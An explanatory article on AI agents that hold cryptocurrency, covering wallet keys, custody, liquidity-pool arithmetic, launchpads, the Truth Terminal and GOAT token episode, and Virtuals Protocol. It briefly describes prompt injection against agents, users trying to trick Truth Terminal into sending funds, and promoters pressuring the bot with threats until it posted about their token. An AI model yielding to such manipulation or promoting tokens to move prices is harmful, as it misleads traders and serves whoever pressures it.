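# AI agents with their own crypto wallets and tokens, 2024 to 2026

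## How a program can hold money on a blockchain

A crypto agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and can move cryptocurrency. Developers began building many of them in 2024. Since then, they have traded, issued tokens and paid for services, and a few have lost large sums by accident or to attackers. The most famous, Truth Terminal, had a wallet containing a joke token named GOAT. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) credits the agent's own promotion with lifting the token's value above $1 million.

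No bank would have opened an account for Truth Terminal. Under the US rules in *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, published in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a bank must obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. It must then verify the customer's identity. The text published by the FFIEC, the bank supervisors' council, defines a customer as "a person that opens a new account". The definition of "person" in eCFR includes companies, partnerships, trusts and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". Software is none of these, though it can operate an account that belongs to a person or a firm, and payment companies sell products for that purpose. The account remains in the owner's name, and the bank can freeze it.

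A public blockchain is a ledger of balances, kept in identical copies on many computers that no single company runs. Those computers accept an instruction to move money if it carries a valid digital signature, and they have no way to check who or what produced the signature.

### Keys, signatures and gas

A program can hold money on a blockchain by holding a private key, which is a very large secret number. On Ethereum, one of the main blockchains, software picks this number at random and writes it as 64 hexadecimal characters. It then computes a public key from the private key, and a 42-character address from the public key. Anyone can send funds to the address, and nobody can practically work out the private key from the address or public key. According to the documentation page *Ethereum accounts*, creating this kind of account costs nothing, and "anyone with the private keys" controls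 it. The coins stay on the ledger, while the holder keeps the key in a wallet, the software or hardware that stores it and uses it to sign transactions.

To move funds, the holder writes a transaction, a short message giving the sending address, the receiving address, the amount and a running number that stops anyone from submitting the same payment twice. The wallet combines this message with the private key to produce a signature. Other computers can check that the signature came from the key behind the sending address without learning anything about the key. A validator, one of the computers that add new blocks of transactions to the ledger, then adds the payment to a block. The Ethereum page *Transactions* describes the sender as "an account managed by a human, not a contract". That was once true of most users, but the protocol doesn't check whether a human manages the account.

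Each transaction costs a fee, known as gas. Ethereum measures the computing work in units of gas and charges a price per unit, which the sender pays in ether, Ethereum's own currency, even if the transaction fails. *Gas and fees* gives the example of a plain transfer, which takes 21,000 units and costs 0.000252 ether at a price of 12 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit. On Solana, the other blockchain that matters most for the early cases, the basic fee is 5,000 lamports per signature, a fraction of a cent regardless of the amount transferred, according to Solana's *Fees*. On Ethereum, an agent that holds other tokens but no ether cannot send a transaction until somebody sends it ether or pays the fee on its behalf. Solana routinely allows a third party to pay the fee.

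Once a blockchain transaction has settled, no central authority can reverse it. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, Algithami (2026) compares a private key to a bearer asset, like cash, because whoever holds it can spend the funds. An ordinary web service issues access keys with limited powers and can revoke them, but a private key has no issuer to revoke it. A thief who copies the key therefore has the same power over the funds as the person who created it.

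### Contracts, tokens and stablecoins

A smart contract is a program that is stored on the blockchain and can hold funds. It has an address but no private key. Its code alone determines when funds leave it, and on Ethereum nobody can change that code after deployment. A contract runs only in response to a transaction from outside, so a person or a program with a key has to send one.

Most tokens on Ethereum are simple smart contracts. The contract keeps a list of addresses and their balances, and has a function for moving units from one address to another. To send a token, the holder signs a transaction addressed to the contract, with the recipient and the amount in its data field. Many tokens give their holders no claim on any income or asset. Traders call these memecoins, and their price depends on how much attention they attract.

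Stablecoins are tokens whose issuer promises to keep their value equal to that of a currency. The one agents use most is USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle. Ether has no issuer who could freeze it. Marino and Juels point out that stablecoin issuers, however, have written functions into the tokens' smart contracts that let them block an address or freeze what it holds. An agent that keeps its savings in USDC therefore depends on Circle, even if only the agent can sign transactions from its wallet.

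### What a crypto agent consists of

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in and produces text, but it cannot sign anything. The ordinary software around it includes a prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions; a memory, which stores earlier messages and results; a set of tools, which are small functions the model can request by writing their names and inputs in a set format; a signing service, which has access to the private key; and a server, which somebody pays for and which runs the whole system in a loop.

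The survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) uses the request "Swap 1 ETH for USDC on Uniswap" to show how these parts work together. The server sends the model the prompt, the relevant memory, the request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text that names the swap tool and fills in the amounts. Conventional code reads that reply, looks up the address of the right contract and assembles a transaction. A validation step may then check the plan against limits. For example, ElizaOS, a widely used open-source framework for building agents, computes a trust score and blocks transactions that fall below a threshold. Some systems then wait for a human to approve. The signing service signs the transaction only after any such checks. A node then broadcasts it, and the result goes back to the model as text.

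*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI systems, distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by this access to tools: an agent "does not merely describe an action but takes it". A developer can also use the extra code to set limits that hold regardless of what the model writes. If the signing service refuses any payment above $50, it will block a $50,000 payment however persuasively the model argues for it. The model's input is a weakness because posts, emails and web pages reach it in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions, and an attacker can plant commands in this outside material. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

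How much independence a program needs to count as an agent is partly a matter of definition. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce, uses the term "autonomous financial agent" only for systems that hold assets and that plan and execute transactions without human approval of each one. This excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules and "co-pilots", which propose a transaction and wait for approval. By this definition, a program whose developer approves each payment is a co-pilot, even if its social media posts make it sound independent.

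### Who holds the key

Since the key is the only thing the blockchain checks, most claims about an agent's independence come down to where its key is.

In the simplest arrangement, a human developer creates the wallet, keeps the private key, and either signs transactions for the agent or puts a copy of the key on the server for the agent's code to use. People in the field call this self-custody because no outside company can move or withhold the funds, but the developer has custody, not the agent. Even if the agent posts about the money as its own, the developer can empty the wallet at any time, and so can anyone who breaks into the server and copies the key.

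A company may hold the key instead. The agent's code then sends requests to the company's servers, which sign or refuse them. Marino and Juels list these custodial wallets, along with the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, among the few places where outsiders can still exert control. Regulators often require these firms to identify their customers. A custodian can therefore refuse a transaction much as a bank can, and there is often a named person responsible for the account.

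Developers can also split the key among several parties, a set number of whom must cooperate to produce a signature. Algithami describes these schemes, known as threshold or multi-party signing, as a way to avoid losing everything when one key leaks. Who controls the funds depends on how many parties must sign. If any two of three can sign, one party alone can neither spend the funds nor block a payment. If the developer and a company must both sign, either can block a payment, and the arrangement is not self-custody because the company can withhold the funds by not signing.

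The most radical option is to keep the key in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper on agents that outlive their owners, describes software that generates its key inside the enclave and seals it there, so that no one, including the deployer, can extract the key or sign in the agent's place. This protection depends on the hardware being secure. It also leaves the developer who wrote the code inside the enclave in control of the conditions under which it signs. A developer who left in a function for sending all funds to a given address could take the money without extracting the key.

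### Pools and paper value

Agents mostly received tokens, not dollars. News reports calculated the paper value of these holdings by multiplying the number of tokens by the last traded price. The proceeds from a sale would depend on the market the tokens were sold into, which for a new token is usually a liquidity pool.

A liquidity pool is a smart contract holding reserves of two assets, against which anyone can trade. Uniswap, an exchange made up of such contracts on Ethereum, lets anyone add to the reserves in return for a share of the pool. Its basic pricing rule, as Uniswap states it, is

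x × y = k

where x and y are the two reserves and k is a number that a trade must not reduce. Let x be the pool's tokens and y its dollars. The price of one token, for a very small trade, is y/x. Somebody who sells d tokens raises the token reserve to x + d, so the dollar reserve has to fall to k/(x + d), and the seller receives the difference. *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026) gives the same rule in the form

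proceeds = y × d / (x + d).

Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $1 million. The price is $0.10, and k is 10 trillion. An agent's wallet holds another 10 million tokens, worth $1 million on paper. If the agent sells them all, the pool then holds 20 million tokens and k divided by 20 million, or $500,000. The agent receives the other $500,000, before fees, which is half of what its tokens were worth on paper. The price for everyone else falls by three quarters, to $500,000 divided by 20 million, or $0.025.

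A seller receives x/(x + d) of the tokens' paper value, where x is the number of tokens in the pool before the sale and d is the number sold. The share therefore depends on the size of the sale relative to the pool. Selling 100,000 tokens into the same pool would bring about $9,900 against a paper value of $10,000, while selling 90 million tokens, worth $9 million on paper, would bring $900,000. The pool cannot pay out more than the $1 million it holds, however many tokens are sold.

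A real sale can bring in more or less than the formula predicts. A seller who waits several months may find new buyers, a second pool, or an exchange with more demand. But other holders may see the sale on the public ledger and rush to sell first. Newer versions of Uniswap apply the formula only within price ranges that depositors choose, which changes the arithmetic for large trades. For a token with one thin pool, the formula still gives a much better estimate of an agent's wealth than the headline figure does.

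### Launchpads and bonding curves

A launchpad is a service that creates a token and its first market for a small fee. Launching a token on pump.fun, the dominant launchpad on Solana, costs a few dollars, according to *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026), a study of every token launched there in September 2025.

Each launch creates one billion tokens. The launchpad offers 793.1 million of them on a bonding curve, a formula by which the price rises as people buy, and holds back the rest. The curve again follows the constant-product rule, but the contract calculates prices as if it already held 30 SOL (SOL is Solana's currency), although it starts with none. This imaginary reserve gives the token a starting price without anyone having to put up money. Once buyers have paid in 85 SOL, the contract moves that SOL and the 206.9 million reserved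 tokens into an ordinary liquidity pool, a step users call graduation. By then the price is almost fifteen times what the first buyer paid.

At graduation, the full billion tokens are worth about 411 SOL at the last price, or roughly $69,000 in the period that Marino and colleagues studied, but the pool contains only 85 SOL. If every buyer sold into the pool at once, they would get about 67 SOL in total, before fees, for tokens worth 326 SOL at the last price.

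Gafarov (2026) explains in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* that the SOL in a curve comes entirely from buyers, so an early buyer's gain is a transfer from later ones. Token creators also earn trading fees. In 2025 pump.fun charged 1.25% on every trade and passed 0.3% to the creator, who therefore earned money whenever others bought or sold, without selling any tokens.

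Very few launched tokens succeed. In the last three months of 2024, when the first agent tokens appeared, the daily share of pump.fun tokens that graduated stayed below 2%, according to *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025). In September 2025, 4,338 of 655,770 tokens graduated, or about 0.66%. Gafarov recorded 200,443 launches in 88 hours in September 2026, about one every 1.6 seconds, and found that 53% of those with complete records never held more than 1 SOL. The true share is probably higher, because the incomplete records are mostly of launches with no recorded buyer. The agents that became famous are rare exceptions, so their results are a poor guide to what a typical agent with a token could expect.

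### Automation and autonomy

Companies that sell wallets for agents often advertise them as making the agent autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conflates two properties. AI researchers call a system autonomous when it acts on its own perception and learning rather than simply following fixed rules, which the paper calls intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous because outsiders cannot tamper with it or shut it down, which is execution autonomy. A smart contract with three lines of fixed code can have a great deal of execution autonomy even though it cannot make decisions. A capable language model on a rented server may choose every trade itself, but whoever administers the server can switch it off.

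Giving that model a wallet changes neither property. It lets the program pay without a human approving each payment, and Allen and colleagues note that conventional financial systems can offer this automation too.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* claims that an agent with sealed keys that pays for its own computing out of its earnings "does not die; it only goes bankrupt", and that anyone can revive it with a small donation. The scenario is coherent, but it assumes that every supplier the agent needs will keep serving it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) reports on an agent on Solana and lists what it needs to keep running: a working blockchain, money in the wallet, a host machine to produce the cryptographic proofs for each step, and an outside signer to certify the agent's inputs. In the version that ran, the operator controlled both the host machine and the signer. This is better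 evidence about existing agents than the scenario is, and it suggests that an operator can still shut them down.

When someone turns off an agent's server, the agent's tokens stay at their address, and anyone who has the key can still move them. If the only key was inside an enclave that no longer runs, the tokens may stay there permanently. Any smart contract the agent deployed before the shutdown will still run when someone calls it.

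### Four questions for each case

The cases from Truth Terminal onwards differ in technology and in how much their developers disclosed, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. Where did the money come from? It may have been a gift, an investment by people who bought the agent's token, a share of trading fees, or payment for something the agent did. Only the last is earning in the ordinary sense.
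2. Who could sign? This means every person, company or piece of hardware able to produce a valid signature, including a developer who kept a spare copy of the key.
3. What became of it? A paper value on one day in 2024 does not answer this. The answer lies in what somebody sold, spent, lost or still holds, and at what price.
4. Who could have stopped it? The candidates are the person who ran the server, the company that supplied the model, the custodian of the key, the issuer of a stablecoin and the exchange where the tokens turned into dollars. Some of them could have stopped the program, and others only the money.

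## Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Truth Terminal is a language model with its own account on X. Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, built it in 2024, partly as an art project and partly to see how models behave outside their usual role as assistants. That October, an anonymous user created GOAT, a memecoin based on one of the bot's running jokes. The bot endorsed the coin, and strangers began sending tokens to a wallet in the bot's name, which Ayrey controlled. Within two weeks the wallet's contents were worth more than $9 million on paper, and news outlets were calling Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

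### Infinite Backrooms

The project grew out of conversations between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, an AI model released in early 2024. Ayrey had been spending his evenings talking to Claude, and he automated the exchange partly to free up that time, according to *Slop World* (2025), a profile by Blake Dodge in Mike Solana's newsletter Pirate Wires. He primed one copy with questions about self-awareness and consciousness. He told the other to simulate a computer, which made it drop its polite assistant manner. The two then talked endlessly, and Ayrey put the transcripts on a website, Infinite Backrooms. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline of the affair, dates the site's launch to 19 March 2024.

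The site collected about 9,000 conversations. Ayrey told Dodge that in roughly a third of them the models converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one conversation, they wrote a mock scripture about "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. Ayrey found the idea catchy, and on 20 April he published a tongue-in-cheek paper about the new religion with Claude as co-author.

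Truth Terminal is a different model. Ayrey started from Llama 70b, which anyone can download and run. He fine-tuned it, which means he continued its training on a smaller set of texts until its output resembled them. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, describes these texts as Ayrey's own conversations with Claude. Blockworks also lists the Backrooms transcripts and the goatse paper. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey says the whole set came to perhaps 500 megabytes.

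A coding mistake gave the model much of its character. Ayrey wanted a copy of himself that could talk to Claude indefinitely, but his code sampled far too often from his messages that had made Claude refuse, so provocations made up most of the training data. The resulting model wrote like a crude, attention-seeking teenager who kept returning to goatse, and its later posts had the same tone and favourite subject.

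Blockworks dates the bot's X account to 17 June 2024, while *Slop World* puts it in July. June fits better, because the bot was already negotiating with a billionaire by 9 July.

### The Andreessen grant

The billionaire was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and one of the account's first few dozen followers. In early July the bot posted that the two were discussing whether Andreessen would buy it and set it free. Andreessen asked whether it would accept a grant instead. According to Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...*, the bot asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen agreed and sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, worth about $50,000. Ayrey confirmed that the money had arrived, according to International Business Times'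 *Permissionless Funding*.

Andreessen's gift is the most direct case in this story of the model's text leading to money, because the bot named its prices and he paid. But he knew he was writing to a bot run by a person, and The Information, a technology news site, describes the gift as an apparent bid to help fund Ayrey's project. Blockworks speculates that Ayrey nudged the bot towards Andreessen, since hundreds of other people were competing for its attention.

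The model may never have been able to use the bitcoin. Ettinger could not establish whether the bot had any connection to the receiving wallet, and found that whoever controlled that wallet moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets.

After the grant, but well before GOAT existed, the bot produced a list of its goals in a Backrooms conversation. They included recursive self-improvement, more computing power, strange films, fart jokes, planting forests and a token launch to raise $5 million. Lazar notes that in August Ayrey also signalled an intention to do something like a token launch.

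### How GOAT began

In the autumn, the bot was posting about a "new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus and vowing to keep writing about it until it existed. By then, X was full of automated accounts that look for popular jokes and promote new coins named after them. One such coin was named after Fi, another AI account on X. It did not become popular, but an exchange between Fi and Truth Terminal drew the attention of the same crowd.

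On 10 October somebody created Goatseus Maximus, ticker GOAT, on the launchpad pump.fun. The creator has stayed anonymous. Even *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), an episode of their podcast that celebrates the bot, credits the coin only to "an anonymous developer". Andreessen has denied owning GOAT or having any connection to it, according to *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), a report by Arkham, which tracks blockchain wallets.

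An X user then invited the bot to post a Solana address so that people could send it some of the new coin. The bot replied with one on 12 October, according to the crypto news site Unchained. Strangers sent it about 1.93 million GOAT, just under 0.2% of the supply.

The model could only produce text, though Arkham describes the bot as having created this wallet. Ayrey said that month that he controlled it.

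Truth Terminal kept promoting GOAT in its posts, and the price climbed. By 24 October the coin had grown from 4,000 holders to 40,000 and had a market capitalisation (the price times all the tokens in existence) of $711 million. That day Binance, a large exchange, launched a GOAT futures contract that let traders bet with up to 75 times their own money. According to *Slop World*, GOAT's market capitalisation later peaked at $1.3 billion. Most of this demand came from people and trading bots betting on each other's next move, and Truth Terminal's posts gave them a steady supply of material to trade on.

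### Who chose the posts

Accounts differ on how Truth Terminal's posts reached X, and therefore on how much of the promotion was the model's doing. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) calls Truth Terminal an AI capable of posting without human intervention. The Information writes that it hyped GOAT without prompting from Ayrey, but Blockworks says that Ayrey approved the posts. According to Lazar, the model saw a limited stream of other people's posts and could write what it liked, but Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to.

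Ayrey's statements are more consistent than the news reports. He said on X that the bot writes all its own tweets and that he does not "inject messaging into its prompting", according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. He told Agnew that he selects "branches". A branch is one of the many ways a language model can continue the same text. The operator reads several, keeps one and lets the model continue from there, so he has a great deal of control over what appears even though the model writes every word.

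Suppose a model endorses a coin in only one continuation out of twenty. An operator who reads twenty continuations will find at least one endorsement about 64% of the time (1 minus 0.95 to the twentieth power), and could then publish it without tampering with the prompt. So even if Ayrey's assurance about the prompt is completely true, we would still need more evidence, such as the discarded continuations, to tell whether the model was strongly inclined to promote GOAT or merely did so once while he was looking.

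Ayrey, who selected the bot's posts, also stood to gain if they raised GOAT's price. He held 1.25 million GOAT, worth $490,000 when The Defiant reported it and over $800,000 a few days later. Other people had given him the tokens, and he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He said he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for that to be fair. None of the reports contradicts this.

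Humans controlled all the money. Truth Terminal had no tool for sending transactions, so it hardly counted as a crypto agent, and it could have moved a token only by getting Ayrey to do it. Lazar says this made it pointless for people on X to try to trick the bot into sending them its funds, as many did. On 23 October the bot posted, "I have no personal autonomy, because I have no wallet." Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, offered to help set up a wallet that it could control. The bot replied by asking what species Russell was. Traders guessed that it meant Armstrong's dog, and the price of an existing dog-themed memecoin called RUSSELL jumped.

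### The first AI millionaire

Truth Terminal became a millionaire on 18 or 20 October, depending on which tokens are counted. Lazar counts only GOAT and gives the later date, when the price reached $0.52 and the bot's 1.93 million tokens were worth just over $1 million. The Block gives the earlier date and credits a jump in the price of Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by the bot's posts.

A few days earlier, the wallet had held almost nothing but GOAT. On 15 October, Arkham valued its GOAT at $635,000 and the whole wallet at $656,000. Ettinger's figure of just under $500,000 for the same week reflects a lower price. At the market capitalisation of about $250 million that he gives, the GOAT alone would have been worth around $480,000.

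On 24 October, Unchained reported that Truth Terminal's wallet held $1.4 million in GOAT and $8 million in other tokens, including SCOOP and Fartcoin. People had been sending tokens to the wallet because anyone checking it would see them, and by late October it held more than 300 kinds. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard and the donations to "cheap advertising". The largest donation, SCOOP, came from fans who had found a passage in the old Claude transcripts outlining a token, half of which was to go to its inventor. They launched the token and sent that half to the bot's wallet.

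The wallet's SCOOP had a paper value of more than $7 million one morning and $4.4 million soon afterwards, but even the lower figure overstated what a sale would have raised. The wallet held half of all SCOOP, so liquidity pools could contain at most the other half. Under the constant-product formula, selling the wallet's share into them would have raised no more than half its paper value, and probably far less, because traders held much of the other half. The GOAT was much easier to sell because the wallet held only 0.2% of the supply and the coin was heavily traded. Lazar thought selling it could probably realise a good part of its value without moving the price.

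The word "millionaire" fits Truth Terminal badly if it means someone who owns a million dollars' worth of assets. The bot could not legally own anything or spend money. One man controlled the wallet in its name, and other people had donated what it held. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had proposed in 2023 that the next test for AI should be whether a system can make a million dollars, and some people on X thought Truth Terminal was about to pass. A sceptic quoted by Ettinger replied, correctly, that the bot had not traded its way up from Andreessen's $50,000 and that people had sent it memecoins for free.

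### A typo and a theft

On 20 October, the day GOAT reached $0.52, the bot wrote "grouops" for "groups". Some of its followers had never seen an AI make a spelling mistake and concluded that a person was writing the posts. Holders sold, and by 21 October the price had dropped nearly 60%, to $0.21, when the GOAT in the bot's wallet was worth about $405,000. The price soon recovered to $0.39 and four days later was about $0.70.

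The traders were wrong to treat misspelling as evidence that a human wrote the bot's posts. A language model predicts how a text is likely to continue, so it is more likely to misspell words after reading misspelled posts. Ayrey said that the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter in a session. GOAT lost more than half its price because its holders were paying for the idea that a machine had thought of the goatse joke, which would be just as funny if a human had written it.

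A week later, thieves exploited the same crowd by taking over Ayrey's personal X account (the bot has a separate one) and promoting a fake token called Infinite Backrooms, or IB. They needed neither the model nor the key. Thuo (2024) reported the hack on 29 October in *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token* and attributed it to a SIM swap. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets a mobile carrier to transfer the victim's phone number to another SIM card, and can then receive the text messages used to reset the victim's passwords. IB reached a market capitalisation of $25 million before falling 98%, and the thieves made about $600,000.

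Ayrey later told Dodge that the culprit was a man in Australia who was gambling the money away in online casinos. The bot's wallet was worth, on paper, many times what the thieves had taken. But Ayrey had promised not to touch its holdings until he had set up transparent governance, so the thieves made money from Truth Terminal's fame before the project did.

### Donations or persuasion

Sceptics see Truth Terminal as the unusual mascot of an ordinary memecoin. On this view, Ayrey made a funny performance artwork, and speculators created coins based on it and sent some to its wallet for publicity. They argue that the model had no plan and only produced outrageous text, while people with money at stake did the rest.

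Others consider the episode a warning. *Truth Terminal*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reconstructs the events, concludes that the case "demonstrates that AI can successfully manipulate markets" and treats it as an early sign of how language models can go wrong. Ettinger quotes a widely shared post by the account AISafetyMemes describing an AI that became obsessed with a meme, spread it like a virus and was getting rich.

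There is good evidence that the posts moved prices. RUSSELL rose after a single odd question about a dog. One fund manager who had money in GOAT told Unchained that the bot gave the coin free marketing. This would encourage a developer who wanted to promote a coin with a language model, whether or not the model intended to move prices.

There is much less evidence that the model was working towards a goal. It listed a token launch among its aims in July and endorsed a token in October. But the same list included planting forests, and neither its training nor its posts suggest that it steadily pursued the aims on it. Between July and October, other people took the steps that mattered. Ayrey published the posts, somebody unknown made the coin, and traders bought it.

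Promoters also tried to manipulate the bot by constantly tweeting at it, hoping it would repeat the name of their coin. It once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. A model that gives in to such a threat is unlikely to be a mastermind, but it could be very useful to someone who learns how to manipulate it. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce the bot's interactions with crypto accounts.

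The best evidence of persuasion comes from Ayrey, who told Agnew that the bot had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". He was the one person whose cooperation it needed to publish or spend anything. He is also the artist, has tokens of his own and has an interest in telling a good story, so his account deserves some caution. Even taken at face value, it describes someone who found his own creation funny and enjoyed going along with it. This would be enough for an agent to gain resources, but it wouldn't show whether the same words would work on somebody who had nothing to gain.

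### The sale and the foundation

In October Ayrey said that he would transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity. He tightened security first, announcing on 27 November that he was moving all the funds to a "globally distributed" multisig, an address that pays out only when several key holders sign. He also said there would be no trades until he had made a public statement on governance. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* reported that some market watchers were uneasy about the move, although GOAT rose 13% that day to about $0.84.

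In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation to hold the wallets and the project's intellectual property. Vasileva reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that lawyers were by then looking for a way to assign the gifted tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with an enormous tax bill based on the tokens' paper value.

The one large sale took place on 21 January. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that Ayrey and a financial committee accepted an anonymous offer for part of the Fartcoin, on condition that the buyer would not resell it in a way that affected the market price. The deal was over the counter, meaning the two sides traded privately rather than through a pool or an exchange. It covered 15 million tokens and left about 5.1 million in the wallet.

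Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, puts the sale at $25 million. That is about $1.67 a token, while the market price two days later was $1.45. Buyers who take a large block and promise not to dump it usually expect a discount, so $25 million may be the tokens' market value rather than the amount the foundation received. Despite the precautions, Fartcoin fell 13% in the day after the news came out.

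Part of the proceeds went into GOAT. Shortly after the announcement, an unidentified wallet swapped 902,374 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT. Many observers suspected that the foundation had made the swap, and the amounts support this. The 3.07 million and the 1.93 million GOAT that the bot had received in October add up to 5 million, or 0.5% of the supply, which is the share Vasileva reports for Truth Terminal after the deal.

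Vasileva values the whole portfolio at $43 million in late January, across more than 500 different tokens. This is the highest of the dated figures but the least meaningful, because a single donated coin, BORI, accounted for more than $25 million of it, and the foundation could not readily sell the donated tokens without, Vasileva warns, "essentially killing the projects" behind them.

| Date | Paper value | Main contents | Source |
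|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | $656,000 | GOAT, $635,000 | Arkham |
| Mid-October 2024 | Just under $500,000 | Almost all GOAT | Ettinger |
| 20 October 2024 | $1 million | GOAT only, at $0.52 | Lazar |
| 24 October 2024 | $9.4 million | GOAT, $1.4 million; SCOOP, Fartcoin and others, $8 million | Unchained |
| Late January 2025 | $43 million | BORI, over $25 million; Fartcoin, $7.4 million; 0.5% of all GOAT | Vasileva |

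Fartcoin began as an internet joke, but Ayrey said that after the sale the foundation could afford to hire staff, give grants and buy processors for the model. The model had helped to attract this money, though it had never signed a transaction. People decided to sell and would decide how to spend the proceeds.

Ayrey calls the foundation a short-term solution and says the ultimate goal is for Truth Terminal to become an autonomous entity. For now, he has appointed a council of what he calls highly ethical humans to act as its agents and advocates. *Slop World* describes the arrangement as a step towards legal personhood that lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. It is a small step, since the law already lets foundations sign contracts and own wallets, and this one gives the model no rights of its own. Lazar observes that the law treats an AI agent as software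 operated by whoever deploys it. He asks whether that will still make sense for an agent that supports itself for years from its own funds, and whether someone could then sue it for defamation.

Meanwhile, Truth Terminal had become better mannered. Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral, was trying to teach it "pro-social" values by having it talk with a small circle of people. In these conversations, the bot repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, but it could not do so unless its human custodians agreed to sign the transfer.

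## Luna and the Virtuals Protocol platform

Luna is an animated singer whose speech, dances and posts come from AI models. On 26 October 2024, three days after Truth Terminal posted that it had no wallet, Luna's software began sending cryptocurrency tips to people on X. Luna belongs to Virtuals Protocol, a company whose platform lets anyone create an agent, issue a token in its name and collect a tax when people trade the token.

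### From TikTok to a launchpad

The founders, Jansen Teng and Wee Kee, began in 2021 with a fund that invested in blockchain games. After the crypto crash of 2022, they started building their own projects, including AI characters for the game platform Roblox and AI influencers for TikTok. One of the influencers was Luna, a K-pop-style performer that danced when viewers sent tips. Teng says in Analyse Asia's *Virtuals Protocol and the intersection of Agentic AI & Web3* that such influencers at first made $5,000 to $10,000 a month.

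This was ordinary income, since viewers paid for a performance. The founders reasoned that if a character could earn money, they could sell shares in it, much as a company sells stock. They first tried to sell the underlying technology but found few buyers. In Cerebral Valley's *Virtuals is building the co-ownership layer for AI agents* (2024), Teng says that the company then turned to "a strong crypto product-market fit: the speculation side". The company opened its token launchpad in October 2024, when traders drawn in by GOAT were looking for the next AI coin.

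### How an agent becomes a token

An agent on Virtuals does not need a token. Coin Bureau, which checked the rules against the platform's documentation on 7 October 2026, reports in its *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* that creating an agent has no base fee. In the documentation's example, issuing a token by the default route costs 100 VIRTUAL, plus gas. VIRTUAL is the platform's currency, and buyers use it to pay for agent tokens.

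Each agent gets one billion tokens, which go on sale on a bonding curve. According to documentation from Pear by Virtuals, a creator who spends 2,000 VIRTUAL at launch, before anyone else has traded, gets 24.8% of the supply. That purchase is about $3,000 at the documentation's price. The 24.8% figure fits a constant-product curve that starts as if it held 6,000 VIRTUAL against the billion tokens. After the 1% tax, the creator's 1,980 VIRTUAL brings the total to 7,980, and 1,980 divided by 7,980 is 24.8%.

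Once the curve has taken in 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token graduates to an ordinary pool on Uniswap. By the same arithmetic, 125 million tokens are still unsold at that point. *BUILDING ON @virtuals_io*, by trustmebros, a team that launched a token called TRUST, describes a pool of 125 million tokens and 42,500 VIRTUAL. At that ratio, a token costs more than fifty times what the first buyer paid, compared with about fifteen times at graduation on pump.fun.

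The platform locks the pool's reserves for ten years, so the creator cannot withdraw the VIRTUAL. But anyone can still sell tokens into the pool. If the holders of the other 875 million tokens sold them all right after graduation, they would get about 37,000 VIRTUAL, before fees, for tokens worth almost 300,000 VIRTUAL at the last price before the sale.

Virtuals also takes 1% of every trade. According to trustmebros, the contract collected this tax in the agent's token and sold it into the pool for VIRTUAL in batches of 100,000 tokens. One batch of TRUST sold for 207 VIRTUAL. The tax put steady selling pressure on the token meant to represent the agent's success.

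### Who receives the tax

Under the original rules, the tax on curve trades went to Virtuals. After graduation, the platform set the 1% tax aside for the agent's owner to pay for maintaining the agent, according to Blockworks' *Virtuals*. By May 2025, creators received 70% of the tax and the platform's treasury 30%, according to Alea Research's *The Operating System for Autonomous Agents* (2025). That is still the normal split on the standard route.

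Virtuals has changed how people buy new agent tokens more than once. In April 2025 it introduced Genesis, a presale in which buyers used points. The investment firm DWF Labs presented it as a way to favour real contributors over bots. Bankless explains that the points expired after 30 days and that no buyer could take more than 0.5% of a token's supply. A later system, Unicorn, dropped the points and the cap. Anyone could buy as soon as trading opened, but the trading tax started at 99% and fell to 1%, to deter bots that buy new tokens in the first seconds. The contract used the proceeds to buy back the agent's token.

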